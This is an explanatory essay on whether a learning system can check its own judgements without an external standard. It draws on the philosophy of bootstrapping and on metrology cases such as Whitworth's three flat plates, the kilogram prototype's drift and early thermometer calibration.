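# Can a learning system learn to evaluate itself reliably without an external standard?

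## What it means to check yourself without an outside standard

Self-evaluation is a system's own estimate of how good or correct its outputs are. People do it when they reread a letter before posting it. Machine-learning models, which are programs that adjust themselves to score better on examples, do it when they grade their own answers and then train on the grades. Such a system may correct its errors or entrench them. People faced the problem of telling which long before computers, because they had to build the first good instruments with nothing better to check them against. Metrologists, who study measurement, tell a cautionary tale about a retired ship's captain in Zanzibar who fires a gun at noon. He sets his watch by the clock in the watchmaker's window, and the watchmaker sets his clocks by the gun, so their agreement doesn't show that either is accurate.

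The philosopher Alistair Isaac retells the story in *Escape from Zanzibar* (2022) and uses "Zanzibar" to mean a set of measured values that fit one another but have no independent tie to the world. The arrangement works well enough between the two men. If they agree to meet at two o'clock, both will turn up at the same time. The captain has a problem when he wants to catch a radio programme from London, because his watch then has to match a clock that nobody sets by his gun.

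The loop can also drift while its parts go on agreeing. In *clock and cannon at noon story*, a post to a mailing list for clock enthusiasts, Cook (2014) quotes another member's calculation for a version of the tale set in Gibraltar. If the gun is a mile from the shop, the sound takes nearly five seconds to arrive, so a watchmaker who sets the clock to twelve on hearing the shot sets it nearly five seconds slow. The captain then sets his watch by the slow clock and fires that much later the next day. After ten years the noon gun would go off around tea time, though neither man would have noticed a gap of more than five seconds on any single day. Cook answers that a competent watchmaker would know the distance and the speed of sound and allow for them. That would stop the drift, but neither man could tell from it when noon is.

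Machine learning has similar loops. In *self-training*, a model trains on labels (the answers attached to examples) or rewards that it produced itself. Like the watchmaker who resets the clock, the model adjusts an instrument according to that instrument's own reading, and any unnoticed error becomes part of the standard for later training. The question is what a system can learn about its errors by comparing its outputs with one another, and what it can learn only from an outside source.

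### Agreement, accuracy, and knowing how accurate

Reliable self-evaluation can mean three things. It can mean that the system's judgements are consistent, so that the same answer gets the same mark each time. The captain and the watchmaker have only this kind of reliability. It can also mean that the judgements are accurate, so that the marks match the real quality of the answers, or that people know how accurate the judgements are and can decide how far to rely on them.

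In measurement, *precision* is how closely repeated results agree, and *accuracy* is how close they are to the true value. A clock that is always exactly eight minutes fast is precise but inaccurate. It has a *systematic error*, which shifts every result in the same direction, whereas *random error* scatters results in both directions and averages out to zero. If b is the systematic error and s is the typical scatter of a single reading, the average of n independent readings misses the true value by b, plus or minus roughly s/√n. Averaging a hundred readings therefore cuts the scatter to a tenth but leaves b unchanged.

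Isaac points out that the two kinds of error have to be found differently. Statistics alone can measure scatter, but finding a systematic error takes a theory of what might be disturbing the instrument, and enough imagination to suspect it. A system can therefore discover its own precision unaided, by repeating its measurements, but repetition does not reveal its accuracy. Suppose the watchmaker hears the noon gun when his clocks read 12:08. He could trust the gun and turn the clocks back to noon, or decide that both are a little off and settle on 12:04. He could also conclude that the gun does not track noon at all, since the captain may now fire it whenever he is hungry. The two readings establish the eight-minute gap, but they do not favour any of these explanations over the others.

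A poor judge can still know how accurate its judgements are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* describes two ways to measure this knowledge. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 80% of the days when she announces an 80% chance of rain, on 30% of the days when she announces 30%, and likewise for every other probability. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, so a perfect score is zero. A grader who is right 60% of the time and claims certainty in every verdict has an average Brier score of 0.40. If he gives the same verdicts with 60% confidence in each, his average score is 0.24.

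Calibration is easy to overrate. The philosopher Alvin Goldman imagined someone whose opinions are true 70% of the time and who holds each with 70% confidence. She is perfectly calibrated, but her confidence does not help anyone tell her true opinions from her false ones. Both measures also require a record of whether it rained, which the forecaster cannot get from her own forecasts.

### What counts as outside

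An *external standard* is a source of correction whose errors do not depend on the system being judged. It need not be perfect. People call sources of quite different strength "external", and much of the confusion about self-evaluation comes from treating them alike.

True labels, the correct answers to the questions the system has attempted, are the strongest external standard. With enough of them, anyone can measure accuracy directly. In practice, the people who write the labels make mistakes, but these do limited harm as long as they are independent of the model's mistakes. Labellers lose this independence if they look at the model's answer before writing their own.

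A mechanical checker is just as strict but checks less. A proof checker, for instance, is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows by fixed rules, whoever or whatever wrote it. It doesn't check whether the theorem is the one anyone wanted. If the model wrote the formal statement as well as the proof, the checker will accept a valid proof even if it proves the wrong theorem.

Other instruments err for different reasons than the one they check. A dipstick may be harder to read and less precise than a fuel gauge but still be a good check on it, because a smear of old fuel on the stick has no effect on the gauge's wiring. But if the car is parked on a slope, the fuel runs to one end of the tank and may make both readings wrong in the same direction. This is a *shared error*, one that several instruments, samples or judges make together, so comparing them does not reveal it. Nobody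 can certify two instruments as independent once and for all, because they are independent with respect to some causes of error and not others.

Practical success is a cruder check. A driver who runs out of fuel while her gauge reads "full" discovers a fault she couldn't have found by watching the gauge, but she discovers it late and doesn't learn which part broke. Success is harder to interpret, because a plan can work for reasons unrelated to the belief behind it. Isaac still gives practical success real weight, because engineers guiding aircraft by radar helped expose an error in the accepted value for the speed of light.

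The weakest candidate is a standard that people set by decision. If Zanzibar decrees that noon is whenever the gun goes off, the gun cannot be wrong about Zanzibar noon. The decree gets people to agree on the time, which is often useful, but it gives them no information about the sun. A decree also does not keep a physical object from changing. Isaac mentions the British Imperial yardstick among standards that drifted. It shrank, and people who measured with it could not have learned this from the yardstick itself.

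### The driver who trusts her gas gauge

Philosophers have studied a version of the Zanzibar loop with one instrument instead of two. In 2000 Jonathan Vogel described a driver, Roxanne, whose gas gauge works well, although she has no evidence that it does. In the version given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity*, she sees that the gauge reads "full," so she believes that the tank is full and notes that the reading matched the tank. She repeats this with many different readings, records a match every time, and concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*.

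Hardly anyone thinks that Roxanne has learned anything, but it is harder to say where she went wrong. Vogel was criticizing *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, the gauge is assumed to be reliable, and deduction and induction are respectable ways to reason, so a reliabilist seems to have to accept every step. Stewart Cohen argued in 2002 that the same problem affects any theory that lets a source give people knowledge before they know that the source is reliable. Requiring proof of reliability first leads to a circle, because to show that a source is reliable one must already know that some of what it delivers is true, and the source of that knowledge must then be proven reliable too. The ancient sceptics used this circle, called the problem of the criterion, to challenge all knowledge.

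In *Tell Me You Love Me* (2010), Titelbaum sets theories of knowledge aside and faults the test itself, calling Roxanne's procedure a *no-lose investigation*. She starts with no justification for believing that the gauge is reliable, and she knows in advance that her inquiry will never give her reason to think it unreliable. If bootstrapping works, she also knows that she will end up justified in believing the gauge reliable if it is. Titelbaum holds that no correct theory of justification can allow all three conditions together, because an inquiry that could not have undermined a conclusion cannot support it either.

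He illustrates this with a king who has heard, from a source he does not trust, that a jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to spend the evening recounting his conquests, or inventing convincing ones if he has none. The jester obeys, and every story he tells is true. The king has still learned nothing about the rumour, because he ordered the stories and would have heard convincing ones either way.

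In terms of probability the point takes one line. Let H be the hypothesis that the gauge is reliable, and E the result that every reading matches what Roxanne takes to be in the tank. Then

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Roxanne knows beforehand that E will happen, so P(E) is 1, the last term is zero, and P(H | E) equals P(H). Her confidence should therefore stay the same. If she also had a dipstick, a match between it and the gauge could raise her confidence, because a mismatch would be possible. Suppose a reliable gauge matches the dipstick on 95% of days and a faulty one on 25%, with each day's result independent of the last. Each match multiplies the odds of reliability by 3.8, and each mismatch divides them by 15. If she starts at even odds, three matches in a row raise her confidence to 98%, whereas a single mismatch on the first day would lower it to 6%.

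Vogel had anticipated a diagnosis of this kind and doubted it, because the process by which I know that I am conscious also can return only one verdict, and it is surely a good process. Titelbaum replies that this case does not fit his definition, since nobody ever lacks justification for believing himself conscious and then sets out to acquire it. The reply seems right, and it limits the principle sensibly. An inevitable verdict can be correct, but it cannot move a person from ignorance to knowledge.

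Many philosophers nevertheless want to let people trust some sources without first checking them. Their best argument is that there is no alternative. William Alston pointed out that nobody can show sense perception to be reliable without at some point relying on it, and James Van Cleve concluded that forbidding this kind of circular support leads to general scepticism. But Alston also saw that if crystal-ball gazing is reliable, its own track record will show this just as eyesight's does, so the method cannot separate good sources from bad. Crispin Wright proposed instead that people are *entitled* to take perception for granted without first justifying their trust in it, an entitlement that does not extend to gas gauges. Others object that a circular argument cannot persuade someone who doubts its conclusion, but this does not explain what is wrong with Roxanne's reasoning, since she does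 not doubt that her gauge is reliable and just doesn't know whether it is. Douven and Kelp, in *Proper bootstrapping* (2013), defend some bootstrapping and argue that fairly modest restrictions are enough to rule out the bad cases.

The middle position, which permits trusting an unverified source but forbids using that trust to conclude that the source is reliable, is awkward to hold. Barnett (2013), in *What's the Matter with Epistemic Circularity?*, gives the example of Roxanne and her fuel gauge. If she may believe on Day One that the tank is full, and she can see that the gauge reads "full", she seems to have no grounds for refusing to believe that the gauge was right that day. After ten such days, she seems to have no grounds for accepting that it has made no errors while withholding judgement on whether it is reliable. Barnett concludes that the mistake is trusting an unverified source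 on any matter at all. That conclusion is hard to accept for eyesight and memory, which is why the dispute continues. It is much easier to accept for an instrument or a trained model, because there is usually something else to consult. Even a person with every right to start by trusting a source has no reason to grow more confident in it each time she takes its word.

Some self-checks can reveal an error, though. *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification* (Cohen, 2010) replaces the driver with a man who tests his colour vision by looking at coloured cards. He reasons that a card looks red, so it is red, so his eyes worked. Cohen grants that the man gains a little evidence if the colours hold steady, because they might have flickered. But a man to whom red things always looked green would pass the same test. The gas gauge allows a similar check. If the needle swings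 from full to empty while the car is parked overnight, Roxanne has caught an error without a dipstick, using only the knowledge that parked cars do not burn fuel.

A *coherence check* tests whether outputs or instruments agree with one another, without reference to the truth. Unlike bootstrapping, it can give an unfavorable result, and it is good at exposing random faults. It would miss a fuel gauge that always reads a quarter of a tank too high. This is an example of an *undetectable error*, one that passes every comparison a given procedure makes. Such an error is undetectable only to that procedure, and a different one, such as measuring the fuel with a dipstick, could quickly reveal it.

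### When agreement is evidence

Roxanne has one instrument and Zanzibar has two. More instruments would help only under certain conditions, which C. I. Lewis set out in 1946 with a courtroom example. Several witnesses, none of them very trustworthy, tell the same story. No single witness's testimony would be enough for a verdict, but their combined testimony may be. *Coherentism, Truth, and Witness Agreement* explains that this is because their agreement would be surprising if they were lying.

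The arithmetic is short. Suppose a question has two possible answers, equally likely beforehand, and a witness who gives the right one 60% of the time whichever it is. If she answers yes, the probability of yes is 0.60. Now a second witness of the same quality, who judges independently, also answers yes. The chance that both are right is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and the chance that both are wrong is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. Given that they agree, they are right with probability 0.36/(0.36 + 0.16), or 0.69. A third independent witness who agrees raises the figure to 0.77. In general, n unanimous witnesses who are each right with probability p give

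pⁿ / (pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ),

and ten of these mediocre witnesses reach 0.98.

The effect of agreement depends on how independent the witnesses are and how often each is right. If the second witness copies the first, the probability that their shared answer is true stays at 0.60, even with a thousand copyists. If she copies half the time and otherwise judges for herself, agreement raises it to 0.63. If the witnesses are independent but each is right only half the time, the probability is 0.50 however many agree. If two independent witnesses are each right 40% of the time, agreement lowers it from 0.40 to 0.31.

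The number of possible answers also matters. Suppose there are ten equally likely answers, and two independent witnesses are each right 60% of the time, with their errors spread evenly over the nine wrong answers. When they agree, they are right with probability 0.95, because they will seldom make the same mistake. If their errors tend towards one popular wrong answer, most of that gain can disappear.

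The coin-tossing witnesses bear on an old dispute about *coherentism*, the theory that beliefs are justified by fitting together. Erik Olsson's survey in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, gives the standard objections. A system of beliefs may be perfectly coherent and have no connection with the world, and for any coherent system there may be another, equally coherent, that contradicts it. Both objections apply to Zanzibar, where the gun and the clocks would agree just as well if everyone's noon fell at three in the afternoon. Most coherentists therefore give a special place to beliefs close to experience. Many of them end up near a weaker view, that coherence can add to whatever credibility beliefs already have, however little, but cannot create it from nothing. The witnesses illustrate this, since agreement adds credibility when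 each is right 60% of the time but adds none when each is right 50% of the time.

Coherence is even more weakly linked to truth for whole stories than for a single shared answer. Olsson, and separately Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, proved impossibility results that cast doubt on whether any measure of a story's coherence can serve as a general sign that the story is true.

The rate of agreement also does not establish how accurate judges are. Suppose two judges agree on 82% of many yes-or-no questions. They might be independent and each right 90% of the time, in which case an answer they share is right with probability 0.99. They might each be right only 60% of the time, with one copying the other on five questions out of eight, in which case a shared answer is right with probability 0.62. Or they might be independent and each wrong 90% of the time, in which case a shared answer is almost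 certainly false. With three or more judges, statisticians can sometimes work out individual accuracies from the pattern of disagreements, if they can assume that the errors are independent and that the judges do better than chance. The votes cannot justify the second assumption, because they would look the same if the correct answer to every question were reversed.

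## Making three metal plates flat with no flat plate to copy

A surface plate is a slab of metal with a flat face. Machinists test whether other parts are flat by laying them against it. A workshop that owns one good plate can copy it, but the first plate is harder to make because there is no flat plate to check it against. By 1829 a London workshop was making plates in sets of three and comparing them only with one another. The method worked very well and is simple enough that one can list exactly which errors it misses.

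The engineer Henry Maudslay used this method in his workshop, and his assistant James Nasmyth described it in an autobiography reproduced on the website anvilfire. Maudslay kept standard plates on the benches so his men could test their work as they went. They rubbed the three plates of a set against one another to wear down the high areas, then took off the last raised points with hard steel scrapers. A finished plate laid on another would float for a while on the film of air between them. Nasmyth thought the method was already an old trick of the trade.

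Joseph Whitworth, who went to work for Maudslay in 1825, made the method famous. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* quotes him as saying that earlier workers had planed and then ground their plates, which were never truly flat. Whitworth scraped his plates instead of grinding them. He spread a thin layer of colouring on one plate and rubbed another over it, and the colour came off in patches that marked the high spots. He scraped those spots away and repeated the test until the two surfaces matched.

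### Why two plates are not enough

Whitworth saw that two plates can touch everywhere without being flat if one is slightly domed and the other slightly hollow, so he adjusted a third plate to fit both.

The algebra is short for a shape that is the same in every direction, such as a shallow dome. One number then describes each plate: the height of its centre above its rim, which is positive for a dome and negative for a bowl. Call these heights A, B and C. Two plates fit when their heights cancel, so if all three pairs fit,

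A = −B, B = −C and C = −A.

It follows that A = −B = C = −A. Only zero equals its own negative, so all three plates are flat.

The odd number of plates matters because four plates compared in a ring (A with B, B with C, C with D and D with A) would pass if domes and bowls alternated. With three plates, at least two must curve the same way unless one is flat, and two domes or two bowls do not fit together.

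The comparisons can also be used to calculate each plate's error. Suppose the centres of A, B and C have heights of 3, −1 and −2 micrometres. The misfit between two plates is the sum of their heights, so it is 2 for A and B, −3 for B and C, and 1 for C and A. The height of A equals the sum of the two misfits that involve A, minus the third misfit, all divided by two, which is (2 + 1 − (−3))/2 = 3. Engineers use the same arithmetic to estimate the noise of each of three clocks.

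*The Whitworth Three Plates Method* (Weinhoffer, 2017) describes a version that requires no calculation. The worker laps the plates, rubbing them together with a fine abrasive. He laps the red plate against the green one until they match, then laps the blue plate to match the red. If red is a bowl, green and blue are now both domes. Lapping green against blue wears down both domes, and the worker repeats the cycle until each plate matches the other two.

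### The twist that passes every pairing

CircuitousRoot, a website that collects historical texts on scraping, calls it an oversimplification to say that two plates equal to a third must be flat, which is how people often explain the method. The algebra above covers domes and bowls, but a plate can also be twisted, with two opposite corners high and the other two low.

To see what happens to a twist, give each plate its own x and y axes, with the origin at its centre, and let h(x,y) be the height of its surface at each point. The worker turns plate B face down onto plate A, like closing a book, which swaps B's left and right. The plates fit when

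h_A(x,y) + h_B(−x,y) = 0

at every point. Now give both plates the same twist, h = cxy, where c sets its size. The sum is cxy + c(−x)y, which is zero everywhere, so the plates fit perfectly. Three plates with this twist pass all three pairings.

Jim Ash's *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces* describes a demonstration that needs only three square pieces of paper. The reader writes H for "high" at the upper left and lower right corners of each sheet and L for "low" at the other two. Folding any sheet over onto its neighbour puts every H against an L.

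More rubbing does not necessarily help. If the worker slides a twisted plate, whose height error is cxy, sideways by a distance a, the misfit becomes cay, which is only a tilt, and the loose plate settles into it. Rotating one plate by half a turn does not help either, because x becomes −x and y becomes −y, which leaves xy the same. But a quarter turn changes cxy to −cxy, so high corners meet high corners and the misfit is 2cxy. If the corners of each plate are 2 micrometres too high or too low, the misfit at the corners is 4 micrometres.

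Ash recommends adding the quarter turn to the procedure. He looked for a more complicated saddle that would survive it, found none, and thought he had a rough proof that none existed. But there is one:

h = xy(x² − y²).

This surface has four ridges and four hollows around its centre. Mirroring it left to right swaps the ridges and hollows, so three copies fit together in the ordinary pairings. They still fit after a quarter turn, which moves each ridge to where another ridge was. Turning one plate by 45 degrees reveals the fault because it puts ridges against ridges, but the same turn doesn't reveal the fault in a similar surface with eight ridges.

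A procedure cannot detect the shapes that pass it, even when the plates are also uneven in other ways. Adding the same twist to any three plates leaves the misfit in every ordinary pairing unchanged, so the twist cannot be detected from the readings. One can find these undetectable shapes before scraping by setting every misfit to zero and solving for the plate shapes. For the ordinary pairings, the solutions are the shapes that all three plates share and that change sign when left and right are swapped.

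### Testing glass with light

Opticians face the same problem with optical flats, which are glass discs with very flat faces. In a Fizeau interferometer, two flats face each other across a gap, and the light they reflect forms bands that show how the gap varies. The instrument measures the same sum as Whitworth's colouring matter, but gives a number at every point.

The ordinary pairings determine each flat completely along the line x = 0. Swapping left and right does not move points on that line, so the algebra of A, B and C applies there. Rotating the flats gives exact profiles along other diameters, but the traditional three-flat test does not establish how these profiles relate to one another.

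In *Absolute testing of flats decomposed to even and odd functions*, Ai and Wyant (1992) recover nearly the whole surface by taking eight measurements and splitting each surface into four parts, each either even or odd in x and in y. A part is *even* in x if it stays the same when x changes sign, and *odd* in x if it changes sign too, and likewise for y. For example, the dome x² + y² is even in both, and the twist xy is odd in both.

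Half turns reveal the parts that are odd in one direction and even in the other. With those out of the way, the three-plate algebra gives the part that is even in both. The part that is odd in both remains unknown. On a circle around the centre, it is a sum of waves sin 2θ, sin 4θ, sin 6θ and so on, where θ is the angle around the circle. The twist is the sin 2θ wave, and xy(x² − y²) is the sin 4θ wave. Each smaller turn recovers half of the waves that are still missing:

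| Turn added | Waves recovered | Simplest wave still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Half turn | None | sin 2θ |
| Quarter turn | sin 2θ, sin 6θ, sin 10θ, … | sin 4θ |
| 45 degrees | sin 4θ, sin 12θ, sin 20θ, … | sin 8θ |
| 22.5 degrees | sin 8θ, sin 24θ, sin 40θ, … | sin 16θ |

Ai and Wyant's eight measurements stop at 45 degrees. In a simulation, they recovered synthetic flats completely when the surfaces contained no wave finer than sin 4θ. When they added finer detail, the method returned zero for the sin 8θ waves and their multiples. This failure is dangerous because the result looks the same as it would for a surface without those errors. Ai and Wyant argue that these waves are usually small on a smooth surface, which is a reasonable assumption about glass but does not come from the eight measurements.

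Reeve reports in *The Calibration of an Optical Flat by Interferometric Comparison* that the US National Bureau of Standards could compare three unknown flats with one another, but calibrated most flats against a master whose profile it already knew.

### What rearrangement can measure

Engineers call such methods *self-calibration* because they measure a part accurately without an object calibrated elsewhere. *Self-Calibration* (Evans, Hocken and Estler, 1996) surveys these methods for measurements of size and shape, covering their common features and limits. *Uncertainty Analysis for Angle Calibrations Using Circle Closure* (Estler, 1998) describes them as combining several measurements with suitable rearrangements of the measuring system. The rearrangement has to change how the error enters the reading, since repeating the same measurement would repeat the error.

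Bricklayers use the simplest version, called *reversal*, when they turn a spirit level end for end. The rule, according to Cutting Tool Engineering's *Reversal techniques in measurement* (2014), is to change the sign of the error but not of the thing being measured. Suppose a shelf rises 3 millimetres per metre to the right, and the level adds an error of 2 in the same direction. The level reads 5 at first and 1 after it is turned around. The average, 3, is the true slope, and half the difference, 2, is the level's own error. The bricklayer can therefore find both with an inaccurate level, as long as the shelf does not move between the readings.

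Sometimes geometry supplies a fact that rearrangement cannot. In Estler's example, a technician divides a circle into n angles and compares each with the same unknown reference angle. This gives n differences but leaves n + 1 unknowns. The missing equation is that the n angles add up to 360 degrees. If four nominal right angles that fill a circle exceed the reference by 2, −1, 0 and 3 arcseconds, their average excess is 1 arcsecond. Their average size is exactly 90 degrees, so the reference must be 1 arcsecond short of a right angle. The four errors are therefore 1, −2, −1 and 2 arcseconds.

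But the size of an arcsecond in this calculation still depends on the instrument that measured the small differences. If the instrument reads 10% too high, every calculated error is 10% too large, and the angles still add up to 360 degrees. Estler notes that multiplying every deviation and reading by the same factor leaves the equations valid. His method therefore needs a calibrated small-angle instrument, but not a calibrated reference angle.

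The same limitation applies to length. In *A self-calibration scheme to monitor long-term changes*, Onishi, Ibaraki and colleagues (2022) find a machine tool's errors using a roughly cylindrical test piece of unknown shape. They can separate the machine's errors from the roundness of the piece, but they have to measure one axis against an object of known length. They write that no self-calibration scheme can find the piece's absolute size when the machine's positioning error is completely unknown.

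Geometry defines flatness, roundness and a right angle, but not the length of a metre. If every ruler and part in a workshop grew by 1%, they would all fit together as before, and the flat plates would still be flat.

### The kilogram that could not be wrong

Mass had no natural zero of this kind. From 1889 to 2019, the kilogram was defined as the mass of the international prototype, a platinum-iridium cylinder near Paris. The International Bureau of Weights and Measures (BIPM) kept it in a vault with official copies and occasionally compared them.

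*The SI unit of mass* (Davis, 2003) reports that over about a century, six of seven copies that BIPM had compared with the prototype gained mass relative to it, most by about 50 micrograms, or 50 parts in a billion. The prototype's mass was one kilogram by definition, so officially the copies had become heavier. Physically, the prototype might have lost mass, the copies might have gained it, or both. An investigator had suggested in 1939 that the prototype had lost some tens of micrograms.

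Adding a third cylinder does not solve this problem the way adding a third plate does. When one plate is turned over to face another, the comparison measures the sum of their heights, so a shared error can double. A balance measures the difference between two masses, which cancels any error they share. The differences A − B and B − C already determine C − A, so weighing C against A can reveal a mistake in the weighing but not whether all three masses have changed together.

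The agreement among the six copies doesn't show that the prototype was the one that changed. The copies were made from the same alloy and most sat in the same vault, so they could have changed together for the same reason. The prototype may also have behaved differently because BIPM had first stored it under partial vacuum with an extra glass cover, but nobody established the cause.

BIPM later found a shared error of this kind among its *working standards*, the cylinders it used for everyday calibrations. According to BIPM's *Calibration campaign in anticipation of the kg*, its staff had noticed these cylinders drifting relative to one another but had missed the drift they shared, because the prototype was unavailable for comparison. When BIPM weighed them against the prototype again in 2014, each had lost between 18 and 88 micrograms since 1992. The mass unit BIPM had been passing on was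 off by 35 micrograms. The cylinders used most had lost the most mass, which pointed to wear.

*Overview of mass calibration work and maintenance of BIPM working standards* (Stock, 2021) describes the remedy BIPM adopted in 2015, which was to divide its standards into groups with very different levels of use and greatly reduce the number of weighings. If use wears the cylinders down, the masses of the heavily used ones should drift away from those of the rarely used ones, and comparing them can reveal the wear.

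The prototype stopped defining the kilogram on 20 May 2019, when a definition based on a fixed value of the Planck constant, a constant of quantum physics, replaced it. A laboratory can now determine a mass without any metal kilogram. A Kibble balance compares an object's weight with an electromagnetic force. Another method calculates the mass of a nearly perfect silicon sphere from the number of atoms in it. These methods have different sources of error, so their agreement is better evidence of accuracy than agreement among seven cylinders of the same metal.

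The laboratories' results do not yet agree well enough for each laboratory to rely on its own. BIPM's *Third Consensus Value of the Kilogram to be Implemented* (2025) reports a comparison among ten institutes and sets a shared value, in force since 1 March 2026. Under it, laboratories subtract 12 micrograms from masses traceable to the old prototype, with a standard uncertainty of 20 micrograms. Future measurements can show whether the prototype is still changing, but not whether it or its copies changed during the twentieth century, because nobody in 1889 could weigh them against the Planck constant.

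## How thermometers were tested before anyone knew true temperature

Comparing three metal plates can make them flat because geometry defines flatness in advance. Early thermometer makers had no such definition of when one temperature lay exactly halfway between two others.

A mercury thermometer shows how far mercury has expanded, which has to be converted into a temperature. Makers usually marked the mercury's level in melting ice as 0 and its level in boiling water as 100, then divided the distance into a hundred equal steps. This scale is accurate only if mercury expands by the same amount for every degree. To check that, an experimenter would have to warm mercury by a known number of degrees, which requires a thermometer already known to be accurate.

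The choice of liquid makes a large difference. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a 2004 book of that name by the philosopher and historian Hasok Chang, gives readings for three liquids at the same temperatures:

| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

Thermometers filled with different liquids agree at 0 and 100 degrees only because their makers set them to agree there. People who cannot observe a quantity X directly must infer it from something they can observe, Y, using a law X = f(Y). But they cannot test the law without already knowing some values of X. Chang calls this the *problem of nomic measurement*, from the Greek word for law.

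All three liquids stand higher in the hotter of two baths, except near freezing, where water shrinks as it warms. Investigators could therefore rank temperatures before they could measure them.

### Correcting the sense of touch

People first judged heat by touch, which can contradict itself. If someone holds one hand in hot water and the other in cold, then puts both into a basin of lukewarm water, the water feels cool to the first hand and warm to the second. A *thermoscope*, a tube of liquid or air with no numbers on it, settles at a single level in the basin. *Epistemic loops and measurement realism* (Isaac, 2019) mentions caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter although a thermoscope shows they are warmer.

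Yet people had first trusted thermoscopes because the liquid rose in things that felt hot. Chang argues that a new standard has to agree with the old one often enough to count as measuring the same thing, but may be used to correct it in other cases. The thermoscope agrees with touch most of the time and gives one reading where touch gives two, so people had a reason to prefer it without knowing any true temperatures.

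Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which people start from an imperfect standard and use its results to correct it. In his history of temperature, people used thermoscopes to correct judgments made by touch, then replaced thermoscopes with numerical thermometers. To assign the numbers, they needed *fixed points*, events that always happen at the same temperature.

### Is boiling water always equally hot?

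In 1693 the astronomer Edmond Halley complained that each workman graduated thermometers by his own private standards. The NYU notes list several proposed fixed points, including melting butter, the cellars of the Paris Observatory and the hottest water that a still hand could bear. People could test such proposals with a thermoscope, which has no numerical scale. If it returned to the same mark whenever it was put into melting ice, that was good evidence that melting ice has a steady temperature.

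The boiling point of water was less consistent. *The Myth of the Boiling Point* (Chang, 2007) describes a thermometer from the 1750s by George Adams, instrument maker to King George III, marked with two boiling points. Water "begins to boyle" at about 204°F and "boyles vehemently" at 212°F. In 1776 the Royal Society of London appointed a committee to settle the matter. One member, the Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc, had already spent four weeks shaking a flask of water to drive out the dissolved air. The water then reached 112.2°C before it boiled, explosively. In the 1810s the French chemist Joseph-Louis Gay-Lussac found that water boiled at 101.2°C in a glass vessel and at 100°C in a metal one. Chang repeated such experiments in 2004 and 2007. He easily found differences of 3°C between vessels, and water with little dissolved air reached 108 or 109°C.

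These results look paradoxical, because they came from thermometers whose makers had assumed that water boils at 100°C. The University of Cambridge's *If the boiling point is indefinite, how can thermometers be made?* explains that ordinary boiling was steady enough to calibrate a thermometer, which could then measure the exceptions. Overheated water cools once it starts to boil steadily, and dissolved air or a rough vessel usually prevents overheating anyway. The committee found that the steam above the water was an even steadier reference, because its temperature hardly changed with the depth of the water or the speed of boiling. It therefore recommended using steam at a standard air pressure. In 1842 François Marcet heated water to over 105°C and found that the steam was only a few tenths of a degree above 100°C.

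The steam point also depended on dust in the air. Around 1880 the Scottish meteorologist John Aitken showed that steam in dust-free air can cool below its usual condensing temperature without turning to water. Earlier investigators had all worked in dusty air, so comparing their results could not have revealed this dependence.

### De Luc's mixtures

Two fixed points don't determine how to mark the scale between them. De Luc tried to settle this by mixing hot and cold water. He reasoned that if he mixed equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points without losing heat, the temperature of the mixture should be halfway between them. He could calculate the temperatures of other mixtures in the same way, then see which thermometer liquid gave the closest readings.

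De Luc used a scale on which water boils at 80. In a mixture that he calculated to be at 40, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, olive oil 37.8, alcohol 33.7 and water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc declared that nature had surely given us this mineral for making thermometers.

De Luc's calculation assumed that water takes the same amount of heat to warm by one degree at every temperature. The English chemist John Dalton rejected this assumption, holding that mixing hot and cold water reduces their total volume and with it their capacity for heat, so the mixture would be hotter than De Luc had calculated. René-Just Haüy, a French mineralogist with a different theory of heat, argued that the mixture would be colder.

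A small error in the assumption that water takes the same heat for each degree would have been enough to change De Luc's conclusion about mercury. Mercury read 38.6 out of 80, which is 48.25 on a scale of 100. If water took 7% less heat per degree in the upper half of the range than in the lower half, the mixture would really have been at 48.25, and mercury would have been exactly right. If water took slightly more in the upper half, mercury would have been further off than De Luc thought. To measure the heat each degree takes, he would have needed a thermometer that he already knew to be accurate.

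Some physicists preferred gas thermometers on theoretical grounds. Gay-Lussac and Dalton had found in 1802 that different gases expand by the same fraction when they warm by the same amount, and Pierre-Simon Laplace derived a uniform expansion from a theory in which heat was a fluid called caloric. The shared rate does not show that the expansion is uniform, since all gases could expand unevenly in the same way. Laplace's derivation depended on assumptions about caloric that nobody could check.

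### Regnault's test

In work published in 1847, the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault reasoned that if a type of thermometer measures temperature, thermometers of that type should at least agree with one another, even if they differ in construction. He called this property *comparability*. Testing for it requires no theory of heat, only the assumption that a body has one temperature at a time, so two different readings cannot both be right.

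For mercury, Regnault varied the glass. He set each thermometer at the freezing and boiling points, then compared them at higher temperatures, using an air thermometer as a common reference:

| Air thermometer | 150 | 200 | 250 | 300 | 350 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury in crystal | 150.40 | 201.25 | 253.00 | 305.72 | 360.50 |
| Mercury in ordinary glass | 149.80 | 199.70 | 250.05 | 301.08 | 354.00 |
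| Mercury in green glass | 150.30 | 200.80 | 251.85 | – | – |
| Mercury in Swedish glass | 150.15 | 200.50 | 251.44 | – | – |

The four mercury readings in each column disagree with one another, which would be evidence against mercury even if the air thermometer were wrong. At the highest temperature, two mercury thermometers differ by 6.5 degrees. The height of the mercury depends on the glass as well, because the glass also expands, and different glasses expand differently.

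An air thermometer is less sensitive to its container than a mercury thermometer, because air expands about twenty times as much as mercury. In Regnault's version, the air stays at nearly constant volume while its pressure rises. If the pressure is 760 millimetres of mercury in melting ice (0 degrees) and 1,038 in steam (100 degrees), then a pressure of 1,177 gives a reading of 150, because the rise from 760 to 1,177 is one and a half times the rise from 760 to 1,038.

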